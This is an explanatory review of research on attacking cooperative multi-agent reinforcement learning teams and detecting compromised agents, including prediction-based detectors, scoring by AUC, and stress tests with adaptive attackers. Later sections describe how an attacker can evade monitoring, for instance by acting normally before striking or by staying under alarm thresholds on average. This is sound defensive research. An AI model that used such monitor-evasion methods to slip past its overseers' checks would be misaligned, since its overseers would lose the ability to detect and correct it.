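# Detecting adversarial attacks and compromised agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

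## Compromised agents in learned teams, and what a detector has to do

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents in a shared environment learn by trial and error, guided by rewards. An agent can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a unit in a video game, a drone or a set of traffic lights. In cooperative MARL, every agent receives the same reward, so the agents learn to do well as a team. Proposed uses include autonomous driving, 5G networks, drone swarms and power grid control.

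Each agent learns a policy, a rule that maps its observations to an action, and that policy adapts to how its teammates usually behave. If an attacker compromises one agent, by feeding it false observations or taking over its actions, the others keep following a joint plan that no longer works. Detection methods monitor the team while it runs and flag any agent that stops behaving as it should. Training the team beforehand to tolerate a bad teammate is a separate defence.

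In Simple Tag, a standard test in the field, three hunters chase one prey across a flat arena. The prey is quick, so the hunters do badly if they all run straight at it, and well-trained ones spread out to close off its escape. Suppose an attacker takes over the hunter on the left, which drifts off a little and lets the prey slip through the gap. The other two hunters see a teammate leave its position. It may be reacting to something hidden from them, it may have a mediocre policy that does this now and then, or someone else may be controlling it. A detector has to tell these cases apart on partial information, preferably before the prey escapes.

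### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a detection paper of 2023, write it as a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, R, P, {Oᵢ}, γ). For the hunt, the symbols mean this:

- N is the set of agents, here the three hunters. The prey follows its own rule and counts as part of the environment.
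- S is the set of states. A state holds the position and speed of everyone in the arena.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations open to hunter i, which may cover only part of the state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to hunter i, such as a push in some direction.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all agents together.
- R is the shared reward, which all three hunters receive when one of them touches the prey.
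- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

At each step t, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action, the joint action changes the state, and the team receives a reward Rₜ. The agents try to maximise the expected discounted sum E[Σ γᵗRₜ]. A single observation may reveal little, so the policy πᵢ chooses actions based on agent i's full history of observations and actions.

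Most of the teams in this literature learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents can pool their information during training, typically in a simulator, but afterwards each one acts alone on its local history. QMIX, a common algorithm of this type, gives every agent a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and adds a mixing network that uses the full state to combine those values into an estimate for the team. Once the team is deployed, only the individual networks choose actions. No part of the deployed system therefore observes the whole team unless the operator adds one that does. But the policies no longer change, so a teammate's normal behaviour is fixed and an observer can learn it.

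In the attack model, the compromised agent plays actions chosen by the attacker instead of those its policy picks from some step t₀ onwards; if no attack happens, t₀ is infinite. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for a function Mᵢⱼ that takes observer i's observations and agent j's actions so far. It should return 0 if j's own policy produced those actions and 1 if it did not, and it should switch to 1 as soon as possible after t₀. The observer needs to know j's actions, so the scheme does not cover an agent that no teammate can observe, but the observer can often infer them. For example, a drone that can see where its neighbour is and where it was a moment ago knows roughly what the neighbour did.

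### What attackers corrupt, and what they know

Attackers can get at a team in several places, and the place decides what a teammate will be able to see.

| What the attacker corrupts | When | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | While the team runs | The agent acts badly because it believes something false |
| Actions | While the team runs | The agent acts badly although its own policy chose well |
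| Messages | While the team runs | The agents that receive the message act badly |
| Training data | Before deployment | The team has learned the wrong thing, and does it consistently |
| The policy itself, by a backdoor | Before deployment | Nothing unusual, until a trigger releases the hidden behaviour |

Attackers can corrupt training data in several ways. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who sits between the learners and their environment and overrides their actions, their rewards or both. They find limits to what changing only actions or only rewards can achieve, and propose combining the two. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents that learn from recorded data, where the attacker can edit the recorded rewards. A detector that monitors behaviour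 at run time is poorly placed to catch either attack, because its baseline for normal behaviour comes from a team whose training was already corrupted.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the policy's architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that "black-box" covers a wide range of access. Earlier black-box attackers could usually record the agents' observations and actions together, and train an imitation of the policy on those pairs. An attacker who can read only the observations, or nothing at all, is much more plausible outside a laboratory.

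Attackers also differ in how much they know about the detector. Kazari and colleagues (2023) include an adaptive adversary who can see the observers' predictions, knows their alarm thresholds, and does as much harm as possible while staying under those thresholds on average. They reason that a detector that withstands this adversary will also withstand less informed ones. A detector that withstands an attacker unaware of it may still fail against an informed one, so a good score against the unaware attacker should count for less.

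### Three attacks and the damage they did

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) describe *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first robustness analysis of cooperative learned teams. In a StarCraft II battle between two sides of five units, they falsified what one unit on the learned side perceived. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes were fairly small, totaling about 8.3 on average across 96 input features that each range from −1 to 1. They reduced the reward by 10.62 points, nearly as much as the 10.65 lost when the attacker fully controlled the unit's actions.

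In the same paper, the win rate fell to 3.4% even when the unit acted at random. Losing one useful member out of five is close to fatal in an even fight, so the cleverness of the attack explains only a little of the drop in wins. The deceived unit's behavior is more interesting for a defender. It walked away from its team at the start, hid until the battle was almost lost, then approached the enemy and died. Anyone who knew how that unit normally plays would have noticed the change within a few steps.

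In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker that controls one team member but has no access to the other agents' observations or parameters, so it can do harm only by behaving in ways that mislead them. They tested the attack on ten small real robots that had to gather in one place. Under earlier attacks the hostile robot moved away and the others gathered as usual, but under this one a second robot followed it and stayed with it instead of joining the majority. Over ten real-world trials per method, the new attack did significantly better than every earlier one (p < 0.05). In simulation it did better than earlier attacks in 10 of 12 tasks, measured by the adversary's own reward. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the misled units reached the enemy in two separate groups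 and spread their fire over many targets, whereas a team without a compromised agent would kill one enemy at a time.

A detector that looks for odd behaviour could easily flag the robot that wandered off with the attacker, even though its policy was intact and its observations were true. An operator who then removed that robot would have helped the attacker.

Andam and colleagues instead test two attackers who know very little. One can read and slightly alter the agents' observations but has no access to actions, rewards or policies. The other can alter observations without reading them. Both try to make teammates disagree about what they see, so that two units, for example, each take a different enemy for the weakest. Across 22 tasks in foraging, warehouse and StarCraft simulations, the attacker who could read observations often matched or outdid one who had also recorded the agents' actions,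 and on two StarCraft maps came close to an attacker with full knowledge of the policy. A thousand steps of recorded observations could be enough for this attack. The attacker who could not read observations did well in foraging and in the warehouse, but struggled to do much better than random noise on three StarCraft maps.

Most of these experiments disturb every agent at once, which leaves no honest observers, whereas detection papers tend to assume one bad agent among honest observers. When Andam and colleagues attacked only some of the agents, the choice of agents made a large difference. In one foraging task with three agents, disturbing two well-chosen agents instead of two random ones reduced the team's return by up to a further 57% of its normal level.

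### Noticing, naming, tracing, withstanding

"Defending" a team can mean four different things, and a method that does one of them may be no use for the others.

The least demanding task is to notice that an attack is under way. In the hunt, this means raising an alarm that something is wrong with the team, without identifying the cause. Identification means naming the hunter that the attacker controls, so that an operator can remove or replace it. Tracing means working out which agent failed first and which ones failed only because they were responding to it. This is trivial when a single hunter drifts off, but it is most of the problem with the robots of Li and colleagues, because two robots ended up in the wrong place and the attacker controlled only one of them. Withstanding the attack means still catching the prey, or at least not doing too badly, and a team might manage this without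 ever detecting the attack.

Lin and colleagues sketched two of these approaches in 2020. Each agent could estimate the action values or reward functions of the others and use the estimates to spot a malicious one, or training could treat every agent as a potential adversary so that the rest learn to cope. Most later detectors use a modified form of the first idea, and robustness training uses the second. Kazari, Shereen and Dán argue in both of their papers that robustness training, even where it softens an attack, gives no "situational awareness": nobody learns that the attack is happening, so nobody can evict the compromised agent or adjust the policies of the others. This seems right, but it doesn't show that awareness is worth more than resilience. That depends on whether anyone can act on the alarm in time.

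### Why not just watch the reward?

The attacker wants the reward to fall, so a falling reward looks like the natural alarm. It is a poor one.

All three hunters receive the same reward, so it doesn't show which of them is compromised. The reward also varies without any attack, because some prey start in a good position and escape a healthy team. A detection threshold loose enough to allow for this variation will miss moderate attacks, while a tight one will raise false alarms when the team is merely unlucky. In a task that gives a reward only on success, the missing reward becomes visible when the chance of success has passed. A deployed team may not have a reward to monitor, since its policies act on observations and needed the reward only for learning.

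The total can also hide real damage. Andam and colleagues point to cases where the agents eventually finish their task but take much longer, using more energy and computing. In their foraging tasks, the length of an episode (one complete run of a task) grew by up to 285% under the strongest disturbance. Under the weakest, the change ranged from a drop of about 6% to a rise of 34%. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues similarly argue, in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, that relying on team returns alone can obscure how agents behave during training.

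A more refined method compares the reward with what the team's own value network predicted. Lin and colleagues point out that such networks are trained on the assumption that every agent will choose its best action, so their estimates become inaccurate once an agent does something else. The comparison is therefore unreliable when an agent has been compromised.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

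Detectors for single agents mostly look for anomalies in the agent's own observations. Giving each team member such a detector adds little overhead. It is a reasonable defense against an attacker who falsifies observations, but it fails against one who controls actions. The hijacked hunter sees the arena correctly and its policy chooses a sensible move, but the attacker replaces that move with another. Because the observations are accurate, checking them doesn't reveal the attack.

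A hijacked hunter might detect its own compromise because it soon ends up in places where it would never normally be, which makes its observations unusual, or because its body doesn't follow its commands. But this self-check helps only if the attacker leaves it running and lets it report the result, which someone who has taken over the machine is unlikely to do.

A central monitor that collects data from every agent avoids this difficulty but has others. Gathering the data takes substantial resources, and agents in many applications keep their observations private. According to Kazari and colleagues, single-agent methods run centrally would also show only that an attack is present, not which agent is compromised. Teammates are better placed to detect the attack. They perceive the compromised agent only through its actions, so the same detector works whether the attacker falsified the agent's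 observations or replaced its actions. However, each teammate has to judge from its own partial view.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector monitors ten episodes of the hunt, each 50 steps long. An attack starts at step 20 in four of them, and the other six are clean. The detector computes a suspicion score at every step, and the episode's score is the highest of these. (Some detectors instead compute a normality score, where low values are suspicious, but the logic is the same.) Suppose the attacked episodes score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the clean ones score 7, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

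The operator now has to choose a threshold for the alarm. The true positive rate is the share of attacked episodes that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean episodes that do.

| Alarm at a score of | Attacked episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
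| 3 or more | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |

The AUC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, plotted over every possible threshold. It also equals the fraction of pairs of one attacked and one clean episode in which the attacked episode has the higher score, which is easier to compute by hand. The four attacked and six clean episodes here form 24 pairs. The attacked episodes with scores of 9 and 8 scored higher than all six clean ones, the one with a score of 6 scored higher than five, and the one with a score of 3 scored higher than three, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

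AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but means it doesn't show how a detector will behave at the threshold an operator uses. Where attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. The rate also depends on whether researchers count false positives per agent or per episode, and a longer episode gives the score more chances to cross the threshold by accident.

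Time to detection is the number of steps from the start of the attack to the alarm. Suppose that the attacks start at step 20 and that, with the threshold at 6, the three alarms come at steps 24, 30 and 41. The delays are then 4, 10 and 21 steps, with a mean of about 12. The mean leaves out the fourth attack, which never raised an alarm, so a detector that misses the hard cases can still have a low mean delay. Whether 12 steps is good depends on the task. An episode lasts 25 steps in the version of Simple Tag that Kazari and colleagues used in 2025.

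### Where researchers test detectors

Nearly all the published numbers come from a handful of simulated environments.

- **StarCraft micromanagement (SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge).** Each unit on one side of a StarCraft II battle is a learning agent with a limited field of view, and the game's built-in AI runs the other side. The map "2s3z" has five units a side and "MMM" has ten.
- **Particle environments.** Simple moving dots on a plane chase, flee or communicate. Simple Tag, the hunt described above, is one of them.
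- **Level-based foraging.** Agents on a grid collect scattered food, and in the harder versions an item yields only if all of them act on it at the same moment.
- **PettingZoo.** This is a software library of multi-agent environments, including versions of the particle games. Detection work with continuous actions uses it for Multiwalker, where two-legged walkers carry a load together, and Pistonball, where a row of pistons pushes a ball along.
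- **SUMO traffic.** SUMO is an open-source simulator of road traffic, in which each agent controls the signals at one junction and the team tries to keep vehicles moving.

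## Predicting a teammate's next action: the detectors of 2022 and 2023

A deployed policy no longer changes, so a network can learn to predict its actions from enough recordings of normal play. Two detectors based on this principle, from 2022 and 2023, estimate how likely an agent is to take each possible action and treat improbable actions as evidence of an attack. They differ greatly in what they require of the defender, and later work mostly followed the less demanding one.

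### A classifier trained on known attacks

*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) combines two kinds of LSTM (long short-term memory network), a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory of it forward. The first is a classifier trained on recorded steps labelled "normal" or "attacked", in roughly equal numbers. It takes the states and actions of all agents over the last few steps as input. The second is a predictor, with a separate model for each agent, which gives a probability for every action the agent could take next.

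The classifier checks each step of play first. If it flags the step, a person investigates. Otherwise, the predictors check the step, which passes as normal only if they gave every agent's actual action a probability above a threshold. The threshold was 0.10 in environments with five possible actions, half the probability each action would have if all were equally likely, and 0.05 in StarCraft, with nine actions. Because the predictors can only add alarms, the combined system catches at least as many attacks as the classifier alone and raises at least as many false alarms.

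The system was tested in three environments. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without telling each other what they observe. In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and must keep an opponent from working it out. The third environment was a StarCraft battle of three marines against three. The attack came from Lin and colleagues and controlled one agent's actions. Its stated aim was to push the teammates' behaviour as far as possible from normal, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how different two probability distributions are).

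The results come as recall, the share of attacked steps that the system flagged, and precision, the share of flagged steps that really were attacked. The attack rate is the share of the episode during which the attacker was active. These are the figures for a white-box attacker:

| Environment | Precision at 25% attack rate | Recall at 25% | Precision at 100% | Recall at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
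| Cooperative navigation | 37% | 83% | 91% | 96% |
| Physical deception | 28% | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| StarCraft, three marines a side | 39% | 91% | 90% | 98.5% |

Lischke and colleagues write that their system can easily detect at least 90% of attacks at an attack rate as low as 25%. This holds for their black-box attacker, where recall was 90% to 95%, but not for their white-box attacker in the two particle environments.

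Precision is the bigger problem. When the white-box attacker was active for a quarter of the time, between 61% and 72% of the alarms were false. The researchers expected something like this, because they trained the model on data that was half attacks and tested it on a different mix. They argue that missed attacks matter more than false alarms. They may be right, but a person has to investigate the alarms, and in most deployments attacks would be much rarer than one step in four.

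The paper also compares the system with five simpler classifiers: a four-layer neural network, a binary LSTM, a random forest, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method. The combined system had the highest recall throughout, and in StarCraft it improved average recall by about 7%. The comparison is a little uneven because four of the five baselines received only the current step, while the binary LSTM also received the three before it. Some of the system's advantage over those four may come simply from its memory of earlier steps.

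The design assumes that the defender already has examples of the attack. The training and test data came from the same attack method, so the results don't measure how well the classifier would detect an attacker who behaves differently. The design also assumes that a central monitor receives every agent's state and action at every step. The predictive half could in principle be trained without labelled attacks, since normal play is enough to learn what an agent normally does.

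### A score for improbable actions

Kazari and colleagues (2023) built a detector that relies only on prediction, without attack examples or a central monitor. They don't cite the earlier paper and seem to have developed the idea independently.

In this scheme, every agent monitors every other. For each teammate j, observer i runs a small recurrent network that takes i's own history of observations and actions and outputs a probability for each action j could take at this step. Training begins after the team's policies have stopped changing and uses 20,000 episodes of ordinary play, with the action j actually took as the correct answer. Each agent in a team of N needs N − 1 networks, so the team needs N(N − 1), which is 6 for three hunters and 90 for the ten-unit StarCraft team.

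The predicted probabilities depend on what the observer can't see as well as on the teammate's habits, so they are spread over several actions even if the teammate never acts at random. For example, a hunter may turn left because of something only it can see, and a hunter on the other side of the arena can at best learn that its teammate turns left 60% of the time in situations that look similar.

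At each step, the observer computes

zₜ = log( probability of the action taken / highest predicted probability ).

If the teammate takes the action that the observer thought most likely, the ratio is 1 and zₜ is 0. Any other action makes zₜ negative, and the less likely the action was, the lower zₜ is. The normality score cₜ is the average of zₜ over the last w steps, or over all steps so far if there have been fewer than w. The observer considers the teammate compromised if cₜ ever drops below a threshold β.

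Suppose that a hunter has five actions and that a teammate predicts them with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With natural logarithms, the scores are these:

| Action | Predicted probability | Ratio to the highest | zₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.17 | −1.79 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.07 | −2.71 |

A healthy hunter takes these actions about as often as predicted, so its average score is 0.60 × 0 + 0.20 × (−1.10) + 0.10 × (−1.79) + 0.06 × (−2.30) + 0.04 × (−2.71), or about −0.65. A hunter that picks among the five actions at random averages about −1.58, the plain average of the last column.

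A single step doesn't reliably separate the healthy hunter from the random one. The healthy hunter's score falls below a threshold of −1.2 on 20% of steps, and the random hunter's does on 60%. Averaging over many steps separates them much better. If the predictions stayed the same and the steps were independent, the average over 25 steps would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 for the healthy hunter and 0.19 for the random one, while their means are 0.93 apart.

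Suppose the observer cannot tell what its teammate will do and gives every action a probability of 0.20. Each ratio is then 0.20/0.20 = 1, so every action gets a perfect score of 0, and the step cannot distinguish a healthy hunter from a hijacked one. This is a limitation, but omitting the division by the highest probability would be worse. Every action at such a step would then score log 0.20, or −1.61, whereas a healthy hunter in the first example would average about −1.16. Teammates would therefore look most suspicious when the observer was least able to predict their actions.

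The detector also can't flag an agent for being too predictable. A healthy hunter takes action A only 60% of the time, so a hijacked hunter that always takes it is arguably odd, but it scores 0, which is better than the healthy hunter's −0.65. The alarm only sounds for low scores, so an attacker who can do harm by always taking the most predictable action will never trigger it.

### An older test with a better threshold

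The ratio at the centre of this score had already appeared in work on a more general question, which is whether an agent behaves according to some hypothesis about it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, used three scores, one of which is the same ratio averaged without the logarithm. (The test is older than that date suggests, since *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, already cites it as work from 2015.)

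Without the logarithm, a single very unlikely action affects the average less. Suppose the observer assigned a probability of 0.001 to the action taken and 0.90 to the most likely action. The plain ratio is about 0.001, which lowers a ten-step average by at most 0.1. The logarithm of that ratio is −6.8, which lowers the average by 0.68. A single nearly impossible action can therefore trigger Kazari and colleagues' alarm. This helps catch attackers who make an obvious mistake, but it can cause false alarms if the prediction network occasionally gives a normal action a very low probability.

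The more important difference is in how the two methods decide what counts as low. Someone has to choose β in advance, but a healthy agent's expected score depends on how predictable the agent is at the moment. That score was −0.65 in the example above, 0 under a uniform prediction, and would be about −0.18 if the observer gave one action a probability of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each. The same β has to work for all these cases. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead generate many imaginary action sequences from the hypothesis, see how the test statistic varies across them, and reject the hypothesis if the real sequence would be rare among them (a p-value below 0.01). Fifty imaginary sequences were enough in their experiments, even with 20 possible actions. The threshold then adapts to the situation and has the same meaning for any score.

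This test made the right decision nearly all of the time with randomly generated behaviours when the ratio was among the scores, but its interactions lasted 10,000 steps, whereas an episode of the hunt lasts 25. It did less well with agents that adapt to each other. A wrong hypothesis can match the agent's true behaviour in every situation that comes up, and an observer who only watches will then never find the difference. Accuracy improved significantly when the observing agent acted at random, which made more situations come up, but this isn't practical for hunters in the middle of a chase.

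### Results against attackers who do not hide

Kazari and colleagues tested their detector in four settings: the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM, Simple Tag with three hunters, and level-based foraging with five agents and four food items on an eight-by-eight grid. In each setting they chose one agent as the victim, let the others monitor it, and counted the attack as detected as soon as any of them raised an alarm. They ran 400 episodes per attack.

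Two of the attacks came from earlier papers. The observation attack is from Lin and colleagues, and the action attack follows *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In that paper, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained one unit as a "traitor", which gains reward when its own side takes damage and loses reward when the enemy does, while its teammates' policies stay the same. On 2s3z, the traitor reduced a QMIX team's win rate from 96.88% to zero over 32 test games. It first ran away from the fight and then interfered with its teammates.

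The AUC figures, with an average over the whole episode so far (w = ∞), are these:

| Attack | StarCraft 2s3z | StarCraft MMM | Simple Tag | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action attack | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Observation attack | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

The detector achieved these excellent results without any examples of attacks in its training data. On the two StarCraft maps, it worked equally well whether the attacker falsified observations or took control of an agent's actions, which supports the argument for having teammates do the monitoring. But these were easy cases, because neither attacker had any reason to behave normally.

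The experimental setup was also easier than a deployment would be. A real team doesn't know in advance which member to monitor, so the MMM team would have to run detectors for all 90 pairs at once, and each pair adds another chance of a false alarm. The operator also doesn't know which observers to trust. The compromised agent is itself an observer, and if one alarm is enough to judge a teammate compromised, an attacker could falsely report an honest one. The experiments avoid this problem by using alarms only from agents that the attacker doesn't control. Kazari and colleagues (2025) mention the obvious remedy, requiring several observers to agree, but their own tests also act on a single alarm.

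Detectors may also flag honest agents whose behavior changes in response to an attack, like the robot that followed the attacker away from its group. Such an agent is still following its policy, so an observer that can see what it is reacting to should in principle expect the reaction. But the prediction networks have learned only from normal episodes, and a team under attack soon ends up in situations those episodes don't contain. Kazari and colleagues' results cover alarms about the victim and don't establish how often the detectors would also have flagged its teammates.

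### How quickly, and over how many steps

Kazari and colleagues count an undetected attack as lasting until the end of the episode when they average the time to detection, so missed attacks raise the average. On the MMM map, where an episode can last 150 steps, the detector needed fewer than ten steps on average for both the action and the observation attack, with a false positive rate close to zero. When the attack started at a random point in the first half of the episode instead of at the beginning, the detector needed about 20 steps or fewer. Kazari and colleagues measure these delays but do not derive the shortest possible delay.

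In Simple Tag, detection took longer relative to the length of the episode because the observers' early predictions are close to uniform. Positions are more or less random at the start of a chase, so an observer finds each of the five actions about equally likely, and normality scores stay near 0 for the first few steps whether or not there is an attack. By contrast, a StarCraft unit on these maps has more than ten possible actions, and the observers give some of them a very low probability, so an attacker who picks one of those stands out immediately.

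Choosing the window size w involves a compromise. In the example, suppose that a hunter plays normally for 50 steps, averaging −0.65, and that an attacker then takes over and plays at random, averaging −1.58. The threshold is −1.2. If the score is an average over the whole episode, the 50 normal steps slow its fall, and the expected score takes 73 more steps to reach the threshold. With a window of 20 steps, it takes 12.

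With a short window, a healthy agent's rare actions can trigger false alarms. The healthy hunter takes action E 4% of the time, and in a window of one step that gives the lowest possible score, −2.71. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the operator would have to put the threshold below −2.71, and then no attack could trigger the alarm. Longer windows average out these rare actions and permit a higher threshold. On the MMM map, with the false positive rate held at 1%, Kazari and colleagues found that short windows forced a low threshold and made detection slow. They advise making the window long enough, which seems right for that map, although the dilution in the example would matter more in a task that runs for thousands of steps.

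Dilution also appeared in their results. When the action attack started at a random point, detection took longer, because the normal steps before the attack kept the average up. For one of their more cautious attackers, a random starting point made detection faster. That attacker's score hardly dropped when the attack began, and scores are highest at the start of an episode, so by starting later it lost the benefit of those high early scores.

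The detector in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), which monitors teams of robots, has a related problem. It also averages the log probabilities of an agent's actions, and it reclassifies each robot as the task goes on. One aggressive robot was labelled anomalous early on, then behaved normally for long enough to bring its average back above the threshold and lose the label. Under Kazari and colleagues' rule, one crossing is enough to raise the alarm, and later normal behaviour doesn't withdraw it. But normal behaviour before an attack still counts towards the average and can delay the alarm, so an attacker who understands the rule could behave normally at first and attack when the damage would be greatest.

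### An attacker who knows the threshold

To find out how much such an attacker could achieve, Kazari and colleagues define a class of "expectedly undetectable" attacks. An attack qualifies if, for every observer and at every step, the expected normality score stays at or above that observer's threshold. The adaptive adversary in their stress test looks for the most harmful attack in this class.

The definition of "expectedly undetectable" is mathematically convenient, but an attacker that meets it can still be caught in most episodes. It only requires the attacker's expected score, an average over many episodes, to stay at or above the threshold, and the actual score in any one episode can be lower. If the expected score and the threshold are both exactly −1.2, the actual score at any given step will be below the threshold in roughly half of all episodes. Since one crossing is enough for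 an alarm, the observers will catch this attacker most of the time.

In symbols, the worst such attack maximises E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹(−Rₜ)], the expected discounted loss of team reward, subject to E[cₜ] ≥ β at every step and for every observer. Nobody can solve this directly. The limit applies separately at each step and depends on a window of past actions, so the attacker's best move now depends on how it got here. The authors therefore replace the step-by-step limits with one limit per observer on the discounted total:

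E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹zₜ] ≥ β/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is what the total would be if the score were β at every step. An attacker under this looser rule may look very suspicious at some steps as long as it looks normal enough at others to compensate.

The paper's proposition is that the best attack under the looser rule does at least as much harm as the best expectedly undetectable attack. If an attack respects the threshold at every step, its first T steps can be divided into windows that each have an expected average of at least β. The expected average over all T steps is then also at least β, for every T. The discounted total, multiplied by (1 − γ), is a weighted average of these running averages, with weights that add up to 1, so it is also at least β, as the looser rule requires. The looser rule therefore allows every attack that the strict rule allows, and having more options can't make the attacker's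 best result worse.

A defender cannot directly calculate the most damage an expectedly undetectable attack could do, but can calculate an upper bound using the looser rule, although this is still hard. If the worst attack under the looser rule reduces the team's reward by 30%, no expectedly undetectable attack can reduce it by more. Few detection papers offer a comparable bound, because most can only report results against attacks that someone thought to try.

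However, the guarantee only bounds the harm done by attackers who respect the threshold on average. It doesn't cover an attacker who does the damage by step 9 and accepts being caught at step 10. The bound is also a true upper limit only if the worst attack under the looser rule is found exactly. In practice, the search uses reinforcement learning, which usually finds a good policy but can't prove that there isn't a better one. The harm that the learned attacker achieves is therefore an estimate of the limit, and the real limit may be higher.

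### What stealth costs the attacker

In the stress test, a parameter λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to looking normal relative to doing harm. At λ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector, and the result is the ordinary action attack. Kazari and colleagues trained attackers with different values of λ and plotted how much reward the team kept against how often the observers detected the attack, at a fixed false positive rate. They scaled the reward so that 1 is the team's reward without an attack and 0 is its reward under the ordinary action attack.

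On both StarCraft maps and in Simple Tag, the attacker could escape detection only by acting much like the agent it had replaced, which meant mostly doing that agent's job. A mildly cautious attacker on the MMM map (λ averaging 0.015) still triggered an alarm within ten steps on average. The best argument for the detector is that the need to avoid it limits what an attacker can do, even when the attack goes undetected, so monitoring has some value that the detection rate alone doesn't measure.

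In foraging, there was no trade-off between damage and avoiding detection. One trained attacker did as much damage as the unrestricted action attack, but the observers detected it only about 20% of the time. In the same task, the detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the unrestricted attack. An AUC isn't directly comparable to a detection rate at one threshold, but the AUC alone gave no reason to expect such a low detection rate for the other attacker.

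Kazari and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the agents' observations may be too weakly related. If a forager's decisions depend on things its teammates can't see, they can't predict its actions well, and their flat predictions give almost any action a good score. Second, the task may require such specific cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour causes a large loss. When several foragers must collect an item of food together, an agent that arrives one step late, or stands next to the food and does something else, can waste everyone's effort without doing anything its teammates would find improbable.

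The paper doesn't test either explanation. The AUC of 0.979 counts somewhat against the first, since the observers could evidently predict well enough to notice an attacker who made no effort to hide. But a careless attacker may take actions that look wrong even to a poorly informed observer. Repeating the test with observers who see the full state could show which explanation is right. If they detected the hidden attacker, the problem would be a lack of information, which better sensors or some communication could fix. If they still missed it, the problem would be in the task, and no detector that relies on improbable actions would solve it.

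This difference strongly affects how far the other three results generalize. Losing one unit in a StarCraft battle hurts the team, but the unit has to do something conspicuous, such as leaving, for the team to lose it. Many proposed uses of cooperative teams look more like foraging, where timing is tight and agents depend on each other at particular moments. Four test settings are too few to tell which pattern is more common.

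All four also give each agent a short list of possible actions. A robot's motors take continuous commands, so applying this score to them requires dividing each command's range into intervals and treating every combination of intervals as a separate action. When Kazari and colleagues (2025) did this in four environments, the AUC against the action attack ranged from 0.758 to 0.972. They still tested against the expectedly undetectable attacker, but replaced the list of actions with a Gaussian prediction, whose normality score has the same expected value at every step.

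## Continuous actions: a Gaussian prediction with a running-sum alarm

A robot with several joints needs several motor commands at every step, and each command is a number on a continuous scale. To score them with the 2023 detector, a defender would have to divide each scale into bins. With q bins for each of d commands, there are qᵈ combinations, and the prediction network needs an output for each.

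In the continuous version of Simple Tag, an action consists of five numbers that determine how a hunter moves. Dividing each number's range into three bins gives 3⁵ = 243 outputs, and ten bins would give 100,000. World Comm is a larger chase game in which four agents hunt a fifth that can hide in forests. The leader of the hunters sets nine numbers at each step, so three bins per number give 19,683 outputs. Dán (2025), in *From Pixels to Policies*, notes that with q bins for each of d numbers, q × d outputs would be enough if the numbers were independent, but in a moving robot they often aren't.

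Kazari and colleagues (2025) predict a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in d dimensions, instead of using bins. This requires 20 outputs in Tag and 54 for the leader in World Comm.

### Predicting a mean and a covariance

As in the earlier detector, observer i runs a recurrent network for each teammate j, with i's own history as input. The network now outputs a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The mean is the action the observer most expects. The covariance matrix describes how far each number in the action usually varies from its mean, and which numbers tend to vary together. The matrix is symmetric, so for an action with five numbers it has 15 distinct entries. With the five means, the network predicts 20 values in total.

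A network that filled in Σ directly could produce an impossible matrix, for example one with a negative variance. The network therefore outputs a triangular matrix L, and the observer computes Σ = LLᵀ, which avoids this problem. Training uses recordings of normal play (5,000 episodes in Multiwalker and Pistonball, 20,000 in Tag and World Comm) and minimises the average of

2 Σₖ log lₖ + yᵀy, where y = L⁻¹(a − μ).

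Here a is the action the teammate took and the lₖ are the diagonal entries of L. An overconfident prediction makes yᵀy large because the action falls far outside the predicted spread, while a needlessly wide spread makes the logarithms large.

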